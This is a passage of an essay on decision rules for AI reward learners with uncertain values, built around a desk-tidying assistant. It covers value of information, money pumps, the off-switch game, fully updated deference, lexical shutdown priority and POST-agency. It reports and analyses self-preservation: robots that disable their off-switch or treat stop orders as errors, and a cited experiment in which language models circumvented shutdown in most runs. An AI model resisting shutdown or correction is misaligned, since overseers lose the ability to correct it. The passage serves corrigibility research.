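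The regret-robust method's designers ran this test themselves and chose the method's settings by searching over several budgets and values of τ. They describe no comparable search for PPO, GRPO or the ensembles. They plot the spread between seeds but list the peak gains without it, so it is hard to tell how reliable the lead of 1.43 over 1.27 is. The peaks were also identified in hindsight, and a developer would need the judge, or something equally good, to stop training at the right moment.

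Another reward model, rather than people, judged the answers. The same model was also used to label the 20,000 comparisons for tuning the proxy and to guide the choice of settings. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single judge cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the reward models under test. Two judges with independent errors, such as an exact checker for tasks with verifiable answers and a reward model from another source, can be used to tell these errors apart. When one judge fills every role, its mistakes can pass into the proxy through the labels, and a policy that exploits them is scored as an improvement.

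## Learning and choosing over time

An agent can often find out more before it acts. Suppose the assistant discovers that it can phone the owner after all. The interruption costs 0.02, and the call reveals w and q exactly. The assistant then boxes the papers or discards them all, whichever is better under that pair, so asking is always worth 0.02 less than the best action. (Charging every possible owner the same 0.02 is one more convention about units.)

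| Score | Discard all | Discard half | Box | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average under the even prior | 0.325 | 0.2875 | 0.300 | 0.341 |
| Lowest expected utility | −0.12 | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Largest regret | 0.30 | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

An averaging assistant asks as long as the call reduces reward by no more than 0.036. An assistant that minimizes maximum regret also asks, because its only regret from asking is the reward lost by making the call. A Γ-maximin assistant boxes the papers without asking. Its worst case is a careful owner who will probably need them, and boxing is already the best action for that owner, so the call would only reduce reward.

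Under Γ-maximin, the call is still not worth making even if one call settles w and q for 100 identical desks, because it lowers the guaranteed total from 18 to 17.98, although it raises the average total from 32.5 to 36.1. The rule does favor learning first when the cautious action is not the best one in its own worst case. In the example of the receipts and letters, keeping both guarantees 0, while learning p and t first guarantees at least 0.25, so under Γ-maximin it is worth giving up as much as 0.25 in reward to learn them.

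I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent with a single prior. Information is free if learning it doesn't change the outcomes. Hearing who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free, because it spoils the book. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains why Good's result holds. Without the information, the agent gets the highest of the actions' average values. With it, the agent can pick the best action in each case, and the average of those best values is at least as large. In the desk example, the two figures are 0.325 and 0.361.

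### Which classes give questions a value

Each pair in the assistant's class is fully specified, so it already determines the best action, and phoning to ask would only lose 0.02. Under the pair (0.7, 0.1), for example, the assistant should discard everything without phoning. The best action differs between pairs, but it is never asking, so asking is not E-admissible, however small this loss is. Asking is maximal, because each of the other actions is worse than asking under some pair.

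If the class also includes a prior that gives probability one half to each of (0.3, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.1), asking becomes E-admissible. Under this prior, asking is worth 0.405, compared with 0.300 for boxing and 0.275 for discarding everything. For a single decision with no further learning, a class of priors can be equivalent to a class of point utilities. This equivalence fails when asking a question is an option, because only someone who is unsure can gain from the answer.

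A reward learner that can ask questions should therefore keep priors over reward functions, not just a list of those that fit its data. If it uses Γ-maximin, its class of priors must exclude any that put all their weight on one pair, since these bring back the worst case of 0.16. An ε-contamination class around the even prior does this, because every prior in it keeps a weight of 1 − ε on the even one. The learner then asks whenever ε is below about 0.67. That figure depends on the even prior, but designers can usually justify excluding certainty, since feedback that fits many reward functions gives no reason to be sure of one.

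Minimax regret gives questions value even with a class of point pairs, because it compares the agent with someone who knows the right pair. Regan and Boutilier's system relies on this to choose its questions. But the rule may overvalue answers. Under minimax regret the call is worth up to 0.165, or 0.136 if the agent could randomise instead, compared with only 0.036 under the even prior.

### Paying not to know

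In the desk example, an agent using Γ-maximin only declines to pay for information, but in other cases it would pay to avoid information. The earlier bets C and D are on a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. The player's chosen bet counts only if a fair die lands odd, and an even roll pays £6 on tails whichever bet the player chose.

A player who has to choose before the roll picks C, which has a worst case of £3, but a player who chooses after seeing an odd number picks D. Judged before the roll, a plan that leads to D has a worst case of only £1, so anyone who foresees this choice would pay up to £2 not to see the die.

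The cause is the violation of independence. As Bradley and Steele recount, Teddy Seidenfeld and others showed that the same thing can happen with any rule that ranks all options but can reverse its ranking of two gambles when each is mixed with the same third one. Seidenfeld later compared Γ-maximin with E-admissibility on this point. E-admissibility gives up the complete ranking but keeps independence, and never makes refusing free information the only acceptable choice.

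### Answers that widen the range

Information can also make an agent less sure. Suppose the assistant knows that q is 0.35 and that half of owners are tidy (w = 0.7) and half are careful (w = 0.3). It can ask, without penalty, whether to "sort" the papers. If the owner takes "sort" to mean clearing papers out, a tidy owner will say yes and a careful one will say no. If the owner takes it to mean putting them in order, the answers are reversed. The assistant has no idea which meaning is more likely, so its class includes every probability from 0 to 1 for each meaning.

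Before the answer, the chance that the owner is tidy is exactly 0.5, so discarding everything is worth 0.325 and boxing 0.300. After a yes, the chance equals the probability that "sort" means clearing out, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same after a no. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. In the worst case the owner is careful, and boxing is then worth 0.18 and discarding everything 0.055. Under Γ-maximin, the assistant therefore boxes the papers whatever the owner says. It can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 0.025 in value to avoid hearing the answer. Under minimax regret its choice also changes, from discarding everything before the answer to discarding half after it.

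Bradley and Steele give an example with higher stakes. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles divided between them in an unknown way. A fair coin picks the urn, and a bet wins 3 if the marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the player learns which urn the coin picked, the bet's expected value is exactly 1. Afterwards it could be anything from −1 to 3, so a player using Γ-maximin turns the bet down. That player would therefore give up almost all of the bet's value to avoid free information.

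Bradley and Steele point out that the members of the committee don't each control the later choice, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that they should all welcome the information, even though each has a single prior. A member who is sure that "sort" means clearing out wants to hear the answer and act on it, but the committee will box the papers regardless.

Maximality and E-admissibility do not determine what the assistant does after the answer, since boxing and discarding everything are both acceptable. Bradley and Steele therefore assign several possible values to asking under each probability model, one for each way the later choices might go. If "sort" certainly means clearing out, these values run from about 0.24 to 0.39, compared with 0.325 for discarding everything without asking. One option rules out another only if, under every model, its lowest possible value is above the other's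 highest. Using this definition, they prove that accepting free information is always acceptable under maximality. The choices that are best under a given model after each answer are among those the agent may make, and by Good's theorem they do at least as well under that model as not learning. But refusing the information can also be acceptable, and so can paying a little to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

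### Two games against an adversary

In the "sort" example, the plan with the best worst case before the owner answers is to discard everything, whatever the answer. After either answer, Γ-maximin selects boxing instead, so the assistant will want to abandon its plan. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, call this time inconsistency. In their example, an agent has to predict a number that is 1 with probability two thirds and 0 otherwise, after an observation whose relation to the number is unknown. The best plan before the observation is always to predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. But after either observation, the worst-case rule has the agent guess at random, which is wrong half the time.

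*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2008) explains the change of mind with two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookie picks a probability model from the class before the observation arrives, so the agent should choose the plan with the best worst case and keep to it. In the second, the bookie sees the observation before picking a model, so the agent should update every model and look for the best worst case again. The inconsistency comes from planning for the first game and then acting as if in the second.

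The game in which the bookie moves before the answer fits the desk example better, because "sort" means the same to the owner whether the answer is yes or no. To make the owner careful after either answer, an adversary would have to change the word's meaning from one answer to the other, much as the adversary with two identical desks gave one owner two reward functions. An assistant that accepts this reasoning should ignore the answer and discard everything.

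The two games have the same solution when the class is rectangular, which here means it contains every combination of a model for the observation with models for what follows each possible observation. Grünwald and Halpern prove this for finite problems in which every model gives every observation a positive probability. A rectangular class for the desk would have to include the possibility that both answers come from careful owners, which contradicts the assistant's knowledge that half of all owners are tidy. With such a class, the assistant would box the papers from the start. It would be consistent but would lose 0.025 on average by ignoring something it knows.

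### The money pump against incomplete preferences

Maximality and E-admissibility do not oblige an agent to refuse information, because they leave some options unranked, but critics say this exposes the agent to another kind of loss. Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow the assistant's only box. The assistant knows in advance that if it lends the box, it will later have to choose between discarding everything and leaving the papers where they are.

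1. The assistant has the box and could put the papers in it.
2. It lends the box, because its class does not rank boxing above discarding everything.
3. It leaves the papers on the desk, because its class does not rank discarding everything above leaving them.

Under every pair, boxing the papers is better than leaving them, by between 0.18 and 0.42. The assistant has given up this gain through two choices that each seemed acceptable. This could not happen to an agent with complete and transitive preferences, because if it considered discarding as good as boxing, it would prefer discarding to leaving. In the usual version of the argument, a trader offers the swaps and makes a small profit, so philosophers call it a money pump.

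The assistant could avoid this loss by keeping the box or by discarding the papers later. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that lending the box is a mistake even so. Once the box is gone, the assistant cannot recover it, so choosing to leave the papers cannot be the mistake. The mistake must be lending the box, and whether that was a mistake cannot depend on what the assistant does afterwards. Gustafsson concludes that an agent should keep an option rather than exchange it for a later choice that might leave the agent worse off and could not leave it better off.

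This precaution stops the simple pump but makes a longer one possible. Suppose the assistant has a good box and will receive up to four offers in turn. The offers end if it accepts one.

- Offer 1 is a slightly worse box.
- Offer 2 is a box that is worse still.
- Offer 3 is to discard everything.
- Offer 4 is to discard everything but leave the desk a little less tidy.

At offer 4, the assistant might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to the less tidy version of discarding and could not lead to anything better than the tidy one, so under the precaution the assistant would accept. Offer 2 is then a choice between the worst box and discarding everything, and the assistant might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to the worst box and could not lead to anything the assistant prefers to the slightly worse one, so it accepts. It ends up with the slightly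 worse box, although it could have kept the good one by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson derives each step from stated principles, but the conclusion is hard to accept. An assistant that refused all four offers would lose nothing and would never choose an option it ranked below another available at the time. The argument works only if the assistant cannot count on itself to refuse them all.

### What the replies cost

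Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that if an agent has turned down an option, it should never later take one it considers worse. Under this rule, the assistant cannot leave the papers after lending the box, so it discards them. The rule never makes an agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option only if at least one of the later possibilities is no worse.

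The drawback is that options the agent no longer has affect what it does. The rule lets an assistant that never had a box leave the papers, but requires one that has lent its box to discard them, even if both face the same desk with the same evidence. Discarding everything is also the riskier action at the desk, since it can be worth −0.12, while leaving the papers is worth 0. If the agent does not foresee its later options, they may all be worse than something it has turned down, and the rule then forbids them all.

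Planning ahead gives a similar result. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) has the agent compare whole plans and follow one that no other available plan dominates. The assistant can box the papers, lend the box and then discard everything, or lend the box and then leave the papers. Boxing the papers dominates the third plan, so the assistant follows one of the other two. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with a dominated result when it knows what will follow from its choices. The proof extends to uncertain events, but it needs an extra condition for agents that simply look ahead and pick a plan at each step. Agents that work backwards from the end don't need this condition.

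The agent has to know its possible plans, and there may be very many of them. A deeper worry is that it will come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. Petersen also shows that when unforeseen options turn up, the agent's past choices can fill in some of the missing rankings, but only up to a limit set by the number of options it cannot compare. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule merely moves the problem to the first step, where the agent picks a plan, and that the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete from then on.

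The objection is largely right about behaviour in a problem the agent has fully foreseen. By the complete class theorem, if the agent may randomise among plans and has finitely many candidate reward functions, a plan that no mixture of others dominates is best on average under some prior. An observer could not then tell the assistant from one that averages over reward functions using that prior. But the assistant could have picked a plan that is best under another prior, which would have been just as acceptable, so what the owner gets may depend on an arbitrary choice.

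Resolute choice goes further than either reply. The agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers something else. This also removes the reason to avoid information, because the agent can always plan to ignore the answer to a question. In the "sort" example, a resolute assistant listens to the owner and then discards everything, for an average of 0.325.

The assistant must keep to the plan against its own judgement at the time. If "sort" means putting papers in order and the owner says yes, the owner is certainly careful, and discarding everything is worth only 0.055. The plan is justified by how it does over both answers, which doesn't help that owner. It also depends on the class of reward functions the assistant had when it made the plan. If the owner's answer shows that they care about something no reward function in the class represents, keeping to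 the plan means repeating a mistake that the assistant could now correct.

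## Deferring to the human and accepting shutdown

An owner can step in when the assistant is about to make a mistake, but this protects the owner only if the assistant has no reason to resist. Whether it has a reason depends on how sure it is of the owner's values and how much it trusts the owner's judgement.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three choices. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but does not know U.

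At the desk, let the action be discarding everything and the default be boxing the papers. Discarding then beats boxing by U = 0.4w − (1−w)·q, which is 0.05, −0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 at the four corners of the class. If the assistant gives each corner a probability of one quarter, discarding without asking is worth 0.025 on average. Suppose instead that it defers to an owner who knows the right pair and never errs. The owner stops it only at (0.3, 0.6), where U is −0.30, so deferring is worth (0.05 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.10)/4 = 0.10.

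In general, deferring to such a human is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the larger of E[U] and 0, and it is greater whenever U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free information, with the human's decision as the information.

The benefit shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. If the owner follows the Boltzmann model, deferring is worth 0.080 at β = 10, 0.057 at β = 5 and 0.023 at β = 1. By β = 1, discarding without asking is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

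Trust is not enough without uncertainty. An assistant that is sure of the pair (0.7, 0.1) expects 0.25 from discarding. Deferring to a perfect owner is worth the same, and deferring to an owner with β = 5 is worth only 0.194. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the human's choice depends on U, and it vanishes as σ approaches zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just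 five statistics.

Designers could try to get a robot to defer by making it less sure about human values than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Critics object that such a robot defers only while it is learning, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the assistant has become sure that the pair is (0.3, 0.1), where discarding beats boxing by 0.05. An owner with β = 5 would still stop it 44% of the time, so the assistant treats an order to stop as a slip and discards the papers. If the assistant is wrong about the pair, the owner can no longer correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Carey with the similar point that a robot with a wrong prior about human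 values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

Remaining uncertainty does not make an assistant defer if it thinks the human's answer carries no information. An assistant that still assigns each corner a probability of one quarter, but thinks the owner's answer is no better than a coin toss, will discard without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A robot may also resist shutdown when it knows something the human does not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a generalisation of the off-switch game in which such private information leads even well-aligned agents to avoid shutdown.

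Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to shut down is evidence. People who interfere, especially emphatically, probably see a danger, and an agent that cares about the result should take this into account. How much the request changes the agent's beliefs depends on its prior. Suppose the assistant gives 99% to the pair (0.7, 0.1) and 1% to (0.3, 0.6), and again β = 5. One order to stop raises the probability of the second pair only to 3.6%, and the assistant would need four independent orders before it stopped. If it had started by giving the second pair zero probability, no number of orders would be enough.

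Partial identification suggests another reply, that the agent should not become so sure in the first place. The tidying robot's class still contains every penalty above 12, so the robot has a reason to defer at the cupboard, where the owner's answer reveals whether the penalty is above 40. This works only if the class contains the true reward function and the agent still judges that asking is worthwhile.

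### Deferring with a class of utilities

If the owner never errs and waiting loses no reward, an assistant that keeps every reward function in the class can justify deferring without a prior. The table lists each option's gain over boxing.

| Option | w = 0.3, q = 0.1 | w = 0.3, q = 0.6 | w = 0.7, q = 0.1 | w = 0.7, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Box the papers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
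| Defer, owner never errs | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Defer, owner with β = 5 | 0.028 | −0.055 | 0.194 | 0.062 |

Deferring to a perfect owner dominates both other options. With the error-prone owner, no option dominates another, so all three are maximal. Minimax regret then selects deferring, which is never more than 0.056 worse than the best option, while Γ-maximin selects boxing the papers without asking.

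This class describes an owner with one utility function that the assistant does not know. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who has several utility functions at once. The human sends the robot a set of preferences, from which it estimates the functions. It then chooses between a new action, the status quo and deferring. Each option's payoff is a list of numbers, one per utility function, and the robot compares these lists by dominance. If it defers, the human approves the new action only if that action dominates the status quo. The paper states four results about deferring:

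| | Robot knows the utility functions | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Never dominated | Never dominated |
| Human sometimes errs | Always dominated | Depends on the case |

Two of these results are too strong. Suppose the human never errs, and the new action gains 10 on one utility function and loses 1 on the other. The robot thinks each function is equally likely to be the one that gains. The human would refuse in both cases, so deferring yields (0, 0). Acting yields (4.5, 4.5) on average, which dominates deferring. The proof treats deferring as securing the better option on each utility function separately, but the human has to accept or refuse the action as a whole.

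The result holds if the robot keeps the two possibilities as a class instead of averaging them. Acting is then worse than deferring under one utility function in each case, so it does not dominate deferring. Here, keeping a class prevents the robot from overriding a human who would certainly have refused.

The claim that a robot can only lose by deferring to an error-prone human whose utility functions it knows is correct when one option is better on every view and the robot is certain which option that is. The claim fails when the utility functions conflict. With q = 0.35, discarding is 0.125 worse than boxing on the careful view and 0.175 better on the tidy view. If an owner who holds both views lets the assistant discard a fifth of the time, deferring averages −0.025 on the careful view and 0.035 on the tidy view, and neither boxing nor discarding dominates deferring.

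Benavoli and colleagues tested only the game with a single utility function. In each of 1,000 runs, a simulated human with a randomly drawn utility function gave the robot 30 noisy preferences. The robot never deferred when it used them to make a point estimate of the function, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three approximations to the full posterior, with only small differences between the three.

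The result for the point estimate follows mathematically, because a random mixture of two options cannot be worth more than the better one. The simulation also shows that even a rough measure of uncertainty is enough to restore some deference. It measures how often the robot chose each option, not how much the human gained.

A robot without uncertainty never defers if replying to it burdens the human at all, even when the human makes no mistakes. Deference can also weaken when a consistent person with several utility functions is forced to compare options, because the person then looks error-prone and the robot trusts their decisions less.

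### Breaking ties in favour of deference

An agent might not defer even when deferring is undominated. Suppose the owner holds both the careful and the tidy view, knows q and never errs, while the assistant assigns equal probability to q = 0.1 and q = 0.6. If the assistant defers, the owner approves discarding only when q = 0.1, because both views favour it only at that value.

| Option | Careful view | Tidy view |
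|---|---|---|
| Discard all | −0.125 | 0.175 |
| Box the papers | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0.025 | 0.125 |

Deferring dominates boxing, but neither deferring nor discarding dominates the other. The acceptable set therefore contains deferring as well as discarding, the action the owner might have vetoed. Benavoli and colleagues write that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. But here taking no action means keeping the status quo, which is boxing, the only dominated option.

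Designers could add a rule that the agent defers whenever deferring is acceptable. In this example the rule loses 0.05 on the tidy view and gains 0.15 on the careful one. In other cases it can lose a lot, because a wide class makes deferring acceptable almost everywhere. With the original class, the phone call that reveals w and q remains maximal until the penalty for making it reaches 0.165, when discarding half the papers dominates it. This penalty is more than four times the call's value under the even prior.

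The rule also depends on the test of acceptability. A call that carries any penalty is never E-admissible in a class of fully specified pairs, so the rule works only with maximality or a class of priors.

The rule also does not help when every reward function in the class favors the same action. Boxing the papers beats leaving them by at least 0.18 under every pair, so if the owner sometimes errs, boxing at once dominates asking whether to leave them, and the assistant will not ask. An owner who prefers a messy desk, and whose preference the class omits, would most need the veto in this case.

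### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should rank above every other goal. The robot should never block a shutdown the human has ordered or cause one the human has not ordered. If it values being on or off independently of its task, its total utility is the utility of the task plus the utility of being on or off. A fixed bonus for staying on gives it a reason to block shutdown, and one for being off gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The robot must therefore receive the bonus for being in whichever state the human has ordered.

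The bonus must also exceed anything the robot could gain from its task by disobeying. Clearing a desk is worth up to 0.67 to a tidy owner, so a bonus of 50 is enough if shutdown would leave 74 desks uncleared, but not if it would leave 75. An infinite bonus would be enough for any number of desks, but every obedient action would then have infinite utility, and the robot would have no basis for choosing good work over bad.

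Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares actions by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only if they tie. Designers would build in this ranking, and the robot would learn only the task utility from data. If the training data did not record the human's orders, a robot would learn to prefer whichever state was more common. *The Oversight Game* describes another lexicographic design, by Nayebi, that also secures obedience without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

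Giving shutdown commands lexical priority goes beyond robust Bayes, which drops only the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of actions. In robust Bayes, each utility function in the class still satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that a small enough chance of any outcome can be outweighed. Lexical priority violates that condition. The designers also set the priority themselves instead of deriving it from evidence about the owner's values. The robot would shut down on command even if carrying on had higher expected utility under every utility function in its class.

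A strict ranking causes trouble when the agent is unsure what will happen. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot whose top rule was "do not kill" could never drive, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the order is clear and other safeguards can deal with the consequences, as when a pilot takes over after an autopilot shuts off. But the same problem arises if the robot might miss an order. Checking for messages once more would slightly raise the chance of obeying, and even that slight gain outranks any task, so the robot would keep checking and never start work. It could ignore very small differences in probability, but then the priority would no longer be strict.

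Telling language models to put shutdown first has worked unevenly. Thorstad describes an experiment in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. A separate team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, so confusion probably caused some of it. Those models date from 2025. A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent tasks and lets the agent check that a request is genuine before it responds.

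### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Between runs of different lengths the agent has no preference, however much better one of them is. An agent with complete preferences is rarely indifferent about when it is shut down, because even if two runs of different lengths were equally good, a small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. The agent then has a reason to prevent or cause shutdown. Thornley's proposal makes preferences incomplete on purpose, whereas in robust Bayes they are incomplete because the agent is uncertain about people's values.

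In practice an agent cannot be sure how long it will run, so each of its options gives probabilities to different run lengths. Thornley assumes that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally would not bribe the seller to bias the spin. On this assumption, an agent with no preference between run lengths compares its options separately for each length.

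Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10% chance of running for a second step and making 2 more. If it resists, it makes none in the first step but has a 90% chance of reaching the second.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
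| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it because, for either run length, it makes more paperclips than it would by resisting. This is a dominance test that compares actions at each run length instead of at each pair in a class. It protects people even from an agent with bad goals, but only if resisting would make the agent achieve less for a given run length. Otherwise, allowing shutdown would not be better for any length and the argument would not apply.

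Thorstad objects that such agents have a high "safety tax", meaning that they perform much worse. In one example, an agent on a grid collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the short run and the long one, even if the long one would bring vastly more coins. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would rather have the money whether or not they go to jail, forgetting that paying makes jail less likely.

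Thornley answers that this kind of reasoning misleads only people who prefer one of the outcomes, such as staying out of jail, and that the agent has no such preference about how long it runs. This defends the agent's consistency, but its users may still want it to run longer. For example, an assistant without that preference would not spend a minute recharging if the only benefit were more time to work.

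Another worry concerns agents that plan ahead. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an agent that follows one goal until someone presses the shutdown button and another goal afterwards. An agent with incomplete preferences might choose at the outset between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does. Both could be acceptable, but an agent that picked the second plan and stuck to it would have a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Thornley's defence against money pumps also has the agent make a plan and stick to it.

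Thornley's design partly avoids this problem, because a competent agent in the real world always gives every run length some nonzero probability. All its options then cover the same lengths, and Thornley argues that its preferences among them are complete. Unlike an assistant with a class of utilities, it would not need a tie-breaking rule to accept shutdown. Thornley reports that the training works in simple reinforcement-learning agents.
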